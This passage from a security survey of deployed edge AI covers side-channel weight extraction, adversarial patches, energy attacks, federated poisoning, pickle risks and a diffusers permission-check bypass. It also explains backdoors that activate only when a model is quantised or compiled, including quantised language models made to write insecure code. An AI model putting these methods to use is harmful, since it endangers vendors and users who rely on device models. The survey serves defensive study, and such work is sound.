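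According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a 2022 attack on edge devices recovered a model's architecture and input image size. This information, especially the image size, made copying the model up to 5.8 times more effective.

Another attack in their review used timing profiles from a phone GPU, the Arm Mali-G52. The profile gives the time each operation took, and a large layer takes longer than a small one. The attackers sorted the times into ranges and identified the architecture of TVM-compiled models with 100% accuracy when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed. Accuracy was still 97.2% when the names of the operations were hidden. This attack needs access to the profile and doesn't recover any weights.

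### Recovering a weight from radio signals

An attacker needs a probe to recover a model's weights without reading the device's memory. The probe measures the faint radio waves that a working chip gives off, whose strength depends partly on the data the chip is processing. Correlation analysis of these measurements recovers the weights one at a time.

To compute a layer, the chip multiplies inputs by weights and keeps a running total:

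*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ

The attacker knows the input *x*ⱼ and has already worked out the previous total, so the weight *w*ⱼ is the only unknown. For each guess at the weight, they calculate the new total for many inputs and predict the signal from the number of 1s in each total's binary form. For example, an input of 5 and a weight of 3 give 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s. The correct guess gives predictions that rise and fall with the measurements.

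In this invented example, the previous total is zero and the true weight is 3:

| Input | Measured signal | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if it is 4 | 1s if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 15.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with signal | | 0.997 | 0.36 | −0.06 |

Once the attacker has the first weight, they know the first total and can move on to the second weight.

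Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers with a GPU that developers build into products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink, placed a probe between capacitors near the chip, and recorded the signal with an oscilloscope at 10 billion samples per second. They also used a board of the same type to learn when each weight affects the signal. A GPU runs many calculations at once, which buries the signal in noise, so they needed far more than four measurements:

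| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to record and align | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Time to calculate each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights, so this was a tiny part of the model. The team had also filled it with random weights instead of trained ones, so the test shows that the method can read weights but not that it can produce a usable copy. At six minutes per weight, extracting five million would take one computer 57 years, or a thousand computers three weeks. Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or a government could afford to extract a full model.

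Deeper layers on the Orin Nano are harder to attack because one instruction multiplies four weights at once, so the attacker has to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Setting three of the four inputs to zero isolates one weight, but an attacker can't set the inputs of a deeper layer directly, and the team hasn't shown that choosing suitable images would work. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but this does little to protect a vendor whose customers have the device and may be the attackers.

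### Recovering layer settings or inputs

BarraCUDA works only if the attacker already knows the architecture. The same group's *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used radio signals and timing to distinguish architectures, but could recognise only known ones.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction for Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models on small devices. Their attack recovers each layer's settings, such as its type, its number of filters and their size. They run candidate layers on the device, compare each one's signal with the target's, keep the best match and move on to the next layer. If each layer had 1,000 possible settings, a three-layer model would have a billion combinations, but working layer by layer would take only 3,000 trials.

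The attack recovered the settings of models including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50 with 99.91% accuracy. An attacker would still have to recover the weights or train new ones. The settings may already be largely known if the vendor started from a published architecture. The attacker must also be able to run their own models on the device, which would be harder on a camera that accepts only the vendor's signed software. NC State, the researchers' university, says they reported the weakness to Google.

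In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the same chip to recover its inputs instead of the model. Edge devices often process faces or medical images, so the victim may be the person in front of the camera.

### Putting a tampered model on the device

An owner can also change the model, which matters when someone else relies on the device. A maintenance contractor might replace the detector in one of the factory's cameras, or a criminal might offer a tampered copy of a banking app on an unofficial app store.

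*DeepPayload* (2021) showed how to add a backdoor to a compiled model without retraining it. The attacker attaches a small network that looks for a trigger and outputs a number *m*, close to 1 if the trigger is present and close to 0 if it isn't. A model file has no ordinary "if" statement, but a few arithmetic operations can do the same job:

output = *m* × attacker's answer + (1 − *m*) × original answer

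If the detector gives a cracked part a 0.9 probability of being defective and the attacker wants 0.02, the output is 0.9 when *m* is 0 and 0.02 when *m* is 1. In tests with images collected from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The addition slowed the model by less than 2 milliseconds and reduced its accuracy by at most 1.4%.

The attack was feasible in 54 of the 116 apps tested. An app is vulnerable if it loads any file with the expected name without checking that the developer made it. Android requires a signature on every app, but it accepts one from any developer, so an attacker can sign the altered app with their own key.

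*MalModel* (2024) describes a similar attack that hides a malicious payload in a model. An automated tool succeeded on 24 of 58 apps. It failed on seven others because their models were encrypted or in a custom format. Even an imperfect barrier can therefore stop an attacker who wants to tamper with many apps with little effort. Many of the remaining apps would have needed only some manual work.

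An app has to verify both the model file and the code that prepares images for it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2023 attack on this code that had a success rate of 81.56% on 320 apps that use Google's ML Kit.

Fault injection is a harder way to tamper with a device. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, or aims a laser at it, to flip a bit or make the chip skip an instruction. An attacker who can replace the model has little reason to do this, but it could help them get past a signature check. Mohammadi and colleagues note that such interference often leaves detectable traces.

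### Secure boot and encrypted storage

A signature check inside an app is weak protection, because someone who can replace the model can usually remove the check. Secure boot starts from code that the owner can't change, a small program in the chip's permanent memory. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that software checks the next, and so on. The vendor can extend the chain to the model file. The checks happen when the device starts or loads a model, so they don't slow the processing of each frame.

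The vendor can also encrypt the weights and keep the key in hardware that releases it only to approved software. A thief who removes the camera's storage chip then cannot read the weights. To get them, an attacker would have to find a bug in the approved software, bypass secure boot or use a probe. This combination is probably the best value for the factory's cameras, but Sen and Dasgupta (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that installing and managing keys securely is difficult across many types of device.

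### Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU

If the approved software has a bug, a TEE can still keep the weights away from the rest of the device. On phones and many cameras, the TEE is usually Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal side and a secure side. Even an attacker with full control of Android can't read the secure side's memory without exploiting another flaw.

The secure side often has only tens of megabytes of memory and usually can't use the GPU. A detector with five million 8-bit weights takes up 5 MB and might fit, but it would run more slowly on the main processor. A seven-billion-parameter language model needs 3.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

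One compromise is to put a few layers in the TEE and run the rest on the GPU. This can fail badly if the vendor started from a public model, as many do. Suppose the last layers are in the TEE. The attacker reads the exposed layers from GPU memory, recognises the public model they came from, and downloads it. They fill in the missing layers from the public version, then train those layers on the camera's outputs. If the vendor's training changed a hidden weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the attacker starts at 0.50 instead of a random number, so they need far fewer outputs than someone training a model from scratch. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list both retraining around fixed layers and using a public pretrained model as ways to steal a model.

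The boundary between the GPU and the TEE can also leak information, because an attacker who controls the GPU can choose the numbers that enter the TEE. If the TEE holds only a final linear layer with 1,280 inputs and returns its raw scores, the attacker can solve for every weight with 1,281 independent queries, as with the logistic regression model.

In newer designs, the vendor chooses the split before training. The vendor leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private layers that run only in the TEE. Because everything on the GPU is already public, the attacker learns little more than they could from the camera's outputs.

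The TEE can hide the values that pass between the two parts by adding random numbers to them. Suppose a public layer multiplies its input by 3 and the private value is 4. The TEE adds 10 and sends 14 to the GPU, which returns 42. The TEE then subtracts 30, which it calculated beforehand, to get 12.

This takes memory as well as time. If a layer outputs 32 channels of 112 by 112 values at four bytes each, the numbers to subtract take up 1.6 MB. Every frame requires a new set, so at ten frames a second one layer uses 16 MB per second. The data also has to cross the boundary twice for each layer protected this way. If each crossing takes 0.1 milliseconds, 50 such layers add 10 milliseconds per frame, not counting the arithmetic.

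### Hiding the signal, and what small devices can't afford

A TEE doesn't block radio waves, so a probe may still pick up signals from the calculations inside it. Metal shielding helps, but the owner can remove it. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), several members of the TPUXtract team tried to make the signal less informative. They trained two or more versions of each protected layer, with different weights but almost the same accuracy, and picked one at random for each inference. An attacker who averages many recordings then mixes signals from different weights.

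This works on existing Edge TPUs without any change to the hardware, but it slows them considerably:

| Model | Versions per protected layer | Time per inference | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 2 | 2.2 ms to 7.5 ms | 0.49 MB to 1.11 MB |
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 8 | 2.2 ms to 11.3 ms | 0.49 MB to 2.10 MB |
| Small image classifier | 2 | 2.2 ms to 5.7 ms | 1.13 MB to 2.33 MB |
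| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 19.5 ms to 62.0 ms | 5.46 MB to 5.69 MB |

A camera that ran the EfficientNet model at 51 frames per second would drop to 16. The chip can't choose between versions with an "if" statement, so for image layers it has to compute all of them and discard the ones it doesn't need.

The security benefit is less certain. The team didn't try to extract weights from a protected model. They used a standard leakage test, which compares the average signal for one fixed input, μ₁, with the average for random inputs, μ₂:

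*t* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/*N*₁ + σ₂²/*N*₂)

Here σ² is the variance of each set of recordings and *N* is the number of recordings in it. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. With two versions per layer, the score for the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because much of the signal there depends on the input rather than the weights.

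Forcing eight versions to be very different brought the scores for most of the second layer below 4.5, but this test used 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000. When a difference is real, the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so a score of 4.5 would rise to about 10 with 100,000 recordings. Horvath and colleagues used millions of recordings in BarraCUDA. The defence would make such an attack harder, but the test doesn't show that it would stop one.

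Microcontrollers, the tiny chips in sensors and household devices, are harder to protect. They run slowly and do one thing at a time, which makes their signals easier to read. Horvath and colleagues list earlier radio attacks on microcontrollers that ran at 20 to 100 MHz, compared with up to 920 MHz for the Jetson boards. A chip with 1 MB of storage could hold the unprotected digit classifier but not even the two-version one. Sen and Dasgupta also note that many microcontrollers lack full TEE support.

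A 2024 survey, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise, found that these chips don't have the resources for obfuscation, ordinary encrypted connections, or masking, which splits each value into random parts so that no single part reveals it. They can usually support secure boot and a setting that blocks outsiders from reading the memory through the debugging port. A vendor whose model has to run on such a chip should assume that a determined buyer can copy the model, and should keep anything more valuable in the cloud.

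## Tests of attacks through sensors, model conversion and shared training

An attacker can interfere with a camera's detector without opening the camera. They can change what the camera sees, supply a model that becomes harmful when the vendor converts it, or join a group of devices that train together and send false updates. All of these attacks work in a laboratory, but their success varies widely in realistic conditions.

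### Optimising a pattern over many views

An altered image that fools a model as a computer file usually stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by optimising one pattern over many views at once. The software renders the pattern at random angles and distances, with random lighting and camera noise, and runs the model on each rendering. It uses the model's weights to work out which small colour changes would most improve the average result, makes them, and repeats with fresh views. The attacker is looking for the altered pattern *x*′ that maximises

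average of ln *P*(target | *t*(*x*′)) − λ × average of *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))

Here *t* is a random view, *P* is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen label, *x* is the original surface, *d* is the visible difference between the original and changed surfaces, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to hiding the change.

In this invented example, pattern A is almost perfect from the front, but the attacker should choose pattern B:

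| | *P* from the front | *P* from the side | *P* in dim light | Average of ln *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −2.31 |
| Pattern B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.71 |

In 2017, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photos from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times, and labelled it a turtle twice. It labelled a baseball designed to look like an espresso as an espresso in 59 photos. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, also from 2017, reported that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a research classifier misclassify it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

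More systematic tests give lower figures. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photos of each from different positions. They had designed the patches with full access to the classifier, and still succeeded in only 45% of the photos:

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
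| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | Not reported |

The 67% is odd, and one or two of the seven objects may account for it. Yuan and Zhang also tried the easier method of pasting the patch onto images by computer. This predicted a 60% success rate for close views at steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked. In further simulated tests, patches that hadn't been optimised over varied views had almost no effect away from the original viewpoint. Varying the geometry during optimisation helped a great deal, but varying only blur or camera quality barely helped.

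A patch also covers part of the object, which can cause detection errors whatever the patch's pattern. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) therefore compares patches with a blank screen and random noise, and criticizes many earlier studies for presenting isolated successes. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the attacker's design.

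### Road signs and cars on sale

Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so an attacker has to design a pattern on a research model and hope that it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported success with this approach against one commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested it on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States.

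The researchers took three published methods of hiding a sign from a camera and used two research models to design patterns for each. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph signs, but only one of the cars recognised both, which left five pairs of car and sign. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations of method, model and pair three times. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. Poor copying is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the research models.

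Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it at every moment when it might detect the sign, whereas making it detect a false sign has to work only once.

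Suppose a car gets ten independent looks at a sign. A hiding attack must work on every look, so one that works on 90% of looks succeeds 35% of the time (0.9^10). A false sign needs to work on at least one look, so one that works on 10% of looks succeeds 65% of the time. Real looks aren't independent, because consecutive frames are similar, but repeated looks still favor the false sign. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

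Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successes were against a car that had it. The patterns must also have transferred poorly from research models to commercial ones. The tests took place at 5 mph in afternoon sun. A car at normal speed would capture fewer images of each sign, so hiding a sign might be easier on a real road.

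False signs have since become much more effective. Two members of that team helped develop DiffSign, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. It uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that the model recognizes as traffic signs. The researchers drove two commercial cars past these pictures ten times in each arrangement, and the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign on 97% of the runs.

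These runs also took place on a sunny afternoon. In separate tests on a research model, a false stop sign worked in 85.4% of cases in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while a false speed limit worked in 96.6% even at night. The disguise was only fairly good. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the picture showed a real sign and 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life. The team judged success on the commercial cars by the dashboard display. It tested stopping only in a simulator, where the car stopped in all ten runs.

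The 6.67% figure covers only attempts to hide real signs, so DiffSign's success doesn't change it. Hiding a real sign from an unknown commercial system still looks difficult.

### Why a fixed camera is an easier target

A car's camera films a sign from changing distances and in all weathers. The factory's camera is bolted in place under constant light, and every part passes it at about the same distance and angle. An attacker has to optimise a sticker for far fewer views, and if they own one of the cameras, they can copy its detector and test stickers through the same lens. Results from close, head-on photos are a better guide to this risk than results from cars.

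In a test relevant to security cameras, volunteers wore printed patches in offices and corridors, with 20 trials at each distance and angle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates at hiding the volunteers from a person detector at angles of up to 30 degrees.

Some filters find a patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several on 540 photos of 30 printed patches, taken in varying light at three, six and nine metres. Two filters, LGS and NAPGuard, removed the patches effectively. A third, PAD, did well on digital images but often mistook people for patches in the real photos. More simply, a factory could photograph each part from two sides and reject it if either view shows a crack, so that an attacker has to fool both.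 It could also reject any part with an unexpected sticker on it, though this would not work on roads, where advertisements are common.

### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered images by including them in its training. For each training image *x* with correct label *y*, the software searches for the small change δ that does most harm to the current model, then adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the error on that altered image:

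minimise over *w* the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. If the search takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The finished model runs at its usual speed, which makes the method more practical for a camera than randomised smoothing, though it gives no proof of robustness.

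RobustBench, the usual scoreboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from this scoreboard classified between 43.21% and 70.69% of images correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a range of 27% to 64% for its own selection. Neither selection includes the best published result, about 74%, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and which still leaves about a quarter of images misclassified.

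The models also become less accurate on unaltered inputs. In VanillaBench, robust models classified 82% to 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinary reference model classified 99.44% correctly. Some of this gap reflects differences in design, but a substantial loss remained when VanillaBench compared models of the same architecture. If the factory inspected 10,000 parts a day and its error rate rose similarly, from 0.56% to 6%, it would make 600 mistakes a day instead of 56, which few factories would accept to prevent an attack that may never happen.

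This training also doesn't cover stickers, which change a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly. A vendor would have to train on stickers specifically. Research on edge devices offers little help. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, roughly a third of the papers on attacking on-device models concern adversarial examples, but none of the papers on defending them do.

Quantisation, which rounds the values inside a network, can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. Suppose a camera rounds these values to the nearest 0.1. A change from 0.21 to 0.23 disappears because both values round to 0.2. But a change from 0.24 to 0.26 grows from 0.02 to 0.1, because the values round to 0.2 and 0.3. Lin, Gan and Han found in *Defensive Quantization* (2019) that these enlarged errors can grow from layer to layer and leave a quantised model easier to fool than the original. They reduced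 the problem by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change.

Quantisation makes gradients less useful to attackers, because most tiny changes have no effect on a rounded value. An attack that relies on gradients may then fail even though the model is no safer. A vendor should measure robustness on the quantised model and include attacks that use only its outputs.

### Inputs that drain the battery

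Some inputs make a device do more computation while leaving its answer correct. Many edge models save power on easy images by using early exits, which are small classifiers partway through the network. If an exit's confidence is high enough, the device skips the remaining layers. An attacker can alter an image so that no exit reaches the required confidence. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues used this attack to remove 90% to 100% of the savings and make a typical setup of small devices 1.5 to 5 times slower.

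Other attacks exploit chips that skip multiplications by zero. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that leave fewer zeros inside the network or make a language model process more tokens. These inputs raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The largest increases came from language models. An image classifier does almost the same calculation for every image, so an attacker can raise its energy use much less.

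An attack that increases the power used for inference raises a device's total power use by a smaller proportion, because the screen, radio and sensor use power too. Suppose inference takes 20% of a camera's power and an attack makes it use five times as much. Total power use rises from 1 to 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8, so a battery that lasted ten hours now lasts about five and a half. A 2023 study reported a battery drain of 25%, but this is hard to compare with other results without knowing how long the attack ran and how much power the device normally uses.

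The attacker also has to keep supplying these inputs. This is easy when the target is an app that processes messages from strangers, and harder when it is a camera, because someone has to leave an object in view. The factory's cameras run on mains power, so the worst effect would be delay. A battery-powered sensor in a field is more exposed because the attack could drain its battery. Its vendor can limit the damage by capping computation per image and per hour.

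### A model that changes when the vendor converts it

If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, any weight from 0.25 up to 0.35 becomes 0.3, so a supplier can choose any value in that range without changing the quantised model. Across millions of weights, these choices can make the original model behave differently from the quantised one.

Suppose a trigger activates three inputs, each with a weight of 0.26, and the detector passes the part if their total exceeds 0.85. In the original model the total is 0.78, so the trigger does nothing. Quantisation rounds each weight to 0.3, which raises the total to 0.9, and the cracked part passes. Rounding errors normally occur in both directions and largely cancel, but the supplier has set these weights so that they all round up.

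To build such a model, the supplier trains one with a backdoor and records the range of values that round to each quantised weight. They then retrain the unquantised model to behave well when the trigger is present, keeping every weight within its range. The unquantised model is now clean, but quantising it brings back the backdoor.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a backdoor that becomes active when a model is converted with the standard tools in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. The team tested three image-classifier designs on three datasets, including one of traffic signs. The trigger had no effect on the 32-bit models, and four backdoor detectors did not flag them. After conversion to 8-bit integers, the trigger worked almost 100% of the time, and the models still handled ordinary images normally.

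Language models are vulnerable too. Many people download one at full precision and run a smaller, quantised copy on a laptop or phone, often in a format called GGUF. The format's more complicated rounding had seemed to offer some protection. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked three models in nine versions of this format. The quantised models wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the originals, and inserted content chosen by the attacker up to 85 points more often. Members of the same group had found in 2024 that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising could disrupt an earlier attack of this kind, because the noise pushes some weights out of the ranges the attacker planned for them.

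A compiler can have the same effect without reducing the precision of the stored weights. It turns the model into fast code for a particular chip, and may reorder additions to do so. The order matters because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

These differences are usually far too small to matter, but a supplier can train a model so that one of them determines whether a trigger works. Chen, Peng and colleagues did this in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), using six models, two kinds of hardware and unmodified official versions of three commercial compilers. The triggers had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards, and leading backdoor detectors missed them. The team also examined 100 of the most popular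 models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs that behaved like triggers after compilation, although nobody had planted them.

Conversion attacks lose less effectiveness outside the laboratory than the other attacks in this section, because they happen entirely in software and use the same converters as real vendors. The supplier must guess which converter and settings the vendor will use, but a few popular tools account for much of the market.

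Vendors should test a model in the form they ship. The factory's vendor should run its accuracy, robustness and backdoor tests on the converted detector, using the same chip as the camera, and repeat them whenever the compiler or its settings change. Comparing the original and converted models on ordinary photographs will catch accidental damage from conversion, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the photographs.

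### How one device poisons a shared model

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, which is the resulting change in each weight. The server averages the updates, usually counting those from devices with more data more heavily, applies the result and starts another round. The data never leaves the devices, so the server can't check it.

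Take ten cameras with equal say and look at one weight. Nine honest cameras each ask to raise it by 1, while an attacker who controls the tenth wants it to fall by 1. The attacker sends −19, and the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, exactly what they wanted. Clipping is the simplest defence. The server shrinks any update that is longer than a set limit, for example 1.5:

| | Attacker's update | Average of all ten |
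|---|---|---|
| Tenth camera honest | None | 1 |
| Attack without clipping | −19 | −1 |
| Attack with clipping at 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

With clipping, the attacker can slow training but can't reverse it. A backdoor is harder to stop. Suppose a second weight matters only when the input contains the backdoor's trigger. Honest cameras don't change that weight, so they send (1, 0), while the attacker sends (1, 1). The attacker's update has a length of 1.41, so the server doesn't clip it, and the average is (1, 0.1). After 20 rounds the second weight has risen by 2, and the model has learned the ordinary task as well as it would have without the attack.

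The server could use the median of each weight instead of the average. In this example the median is (1, 0), which removes the backdoor. But if one honest camera watches the only line that makes brass parts, the median also discards what that camera has learned. Dang and colleagues explain that such rules work best when honest updates are similar. When devices hold very different data, honest updates can look like outliers and malicious ones are harder to spot. Averaging small random groups of updates before applying the rule can partly correct this.

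Privacy protection also makes shared training harder to defend. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the updates, because an individual update can reveal training data. Sen and Dasgupta note that this also stops the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of an attack. The server can't clip individual updates either, so each device would have to prove that its update is short enough.

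### Poisoning at production scale

Laboratory attacks can be very effective, but some assume a level of access that would be hard to get in practice. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used an enlarged update, like the −19 above, to plant a backdoor that worked 100% of the time after a single round. Other researchers designed attacks to get past medians and similar rules, but often let the attacker control 20% of the devices. That is easy to arrange in a simulation with 100 devices, but controlling a fifth of the phones running a popular keyboard app could require breaking into millions of them.

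Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) tested attacks under more realistic conditions in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They argued that an attacker on a large production system could control at most 0.1% of devices, and that the server selects only a small share of devices in each round. Under these conditions, attacks meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy had little effect, even when the server used only simple defences such as clipping.

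The arithmetic supports them. If 1,000 of a million phones are malicious and each round uses 1,000 phones, each round includes one malicious phone on average. With the same clipping limit as before, that phone can shift the average by at most 0.0025, compared with 0.25 in the group of ten.

However, their study didn't cover backdoors, which need fewer devices. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already planted one in a word-prediction model by controlling 0.01% of participants, though the server in that test didn't clip updates. Researchers later questioned the 0.1% limit as well, because an attacker may be able to register fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) uses fake devices that push the model in the same direction in every round, so that small changes add up instead of cancelling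 out. The attack defeated eight defences without knowledge of the honest devices' updates. It is a serious threat to an app that anyone can install on an emulated phone. A vendor can make the attack much harder by accepting updates only from devices that hold a key installed at the factory.

The reassuring results apply to very large systems. If the camera vendor has sold 400 cameras and a dishonest customer owns ten, that customer controls 2.5% of the devices, 25 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Each of those cameras also has a genuine key. Federated learning makes sense for phones because people's messages are private, which photographs of metal brackets mostly aren't. This vendor would do better to collect the doubtful frames and have its own staff label them.

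## Code audits and scans of deployed AI software

Security researchers can examine deployed AI software by reading its code for flaws, or by scanning the internet, model repositories and app stores to count the copies an attacker could reach. Audits have found long-known types of flaws in software that is only a few years old. Scans have found a lot of this software that outsiders can reach, though the headline counts are usually too high.

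A published flaw normally has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. The scores are rough; for example, The Hacker News (2025) lists both 6.3 and 9.3 for the same flaw in Meta's Llama software.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A running Python program holds a model in memory as a set of connected objects. Saving the model converts these objects into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which PyTorch's usual model files use.

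A pickle file is a short program. Some of its instructions are simple, like "take this number" or "put these items in a list". But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the format also has an instruction that fetches a function by name and calls it with given values. For example, a pickle of the date 5 May 2026 makes Python fetch the function that creates dates and call it with 2026, 5 and 5.

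A pickle file can name a function for Python to call while loading it. By default, Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding data, so the file can name one that runs a command on the computer. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives this as the reason loading a malicious pickle can run arbitrary code. The code runs during loading, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late to stop it.

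An attacker only has to get a malicious pickle file loaded. For a downloaded model, that means being the supplier or breaking into the supplier's account. Some servers also accept pickled messages over a network, so anyone who can connect to them can attack them. Python's documentation warns against unpickling data from untrusted sources, but developers still use the format because it is convenient. Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, though the code that reads them can have other bugs.

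### A check in the wrong place

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio. Some of these models need code that isn't in the library, so their repositories include a Python file with the weights. To stop strangers' code from running unnoticed, diffusers is supposed to refuse to load such a repository unless the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option.

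In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) describe several ways around this refusal, two of which they found at the security company Zafran. Loading a model took two steps. The download step fetched the configuration file, checked whether it specified custom code, and fetched the other files. The loading step then read the configuration again and determined separately which code to run. Only the download step checked for the user's permission, so custom code could run without it if the two steps reached different results.

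In CVE-2026-44827, the download and loading steps handled a missing file name differently. If the user hadn't named a custom file, the loading step turned the empty setting into a real file name and ran that file if the repository contained one. The download step didn't treat the file as custom code. The model could still work normally, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

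CVE-2026-45804 arose because the download step made two separate requests, each of which fetched the newest version of the repository at that moment. If the owner changed the configuration between the requests, the software checked the old version and ran the new one. In Zafran's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, an average of 0.035 of them would be in the gap at any moment, so the owner would catch about one person for every 29 changes. An attacker would therefore have almost no chance of catching a chosen victim, but could catch some users of a widely downloaded model.

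Another researcher reported three more cases, which CVE-2026-44513 covers. In one, the model and the custom code came from different repositories, but the check covered only the files beside the model. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so diffusers skipped the download step and the check with it. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), gives the same root cause for all three.

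Zafran reported its two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed the whole group in version 0.38.0, which Zaban and Shani date to 30 April and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates to 1 May. The new version checks for permission when the library loads the code. This is better than fixing each flaw separately because it doesn't rely on two pieces of software producing the same result.

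An attacker who controlled a repository could gain access to every file and password that the loading program could reach. Zaban and Shani describe no real attacks through these flaws. They also found a related problem in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. A user who approved a repository's code might then receive a newer version, which would run despite a printed warning. The factory's vendor can avoid this by pinning, which means asking for one exact version of a repository instead of the newest.

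### An unchecked size in a model file

Ollama lets people run language models on their own computers and servers. It reads GGUF files, which begin with a header that lists each block of weights and its size. When quantising an uploaded model, Ollama used the sizes in the header without checking them against the amount of data in the file.

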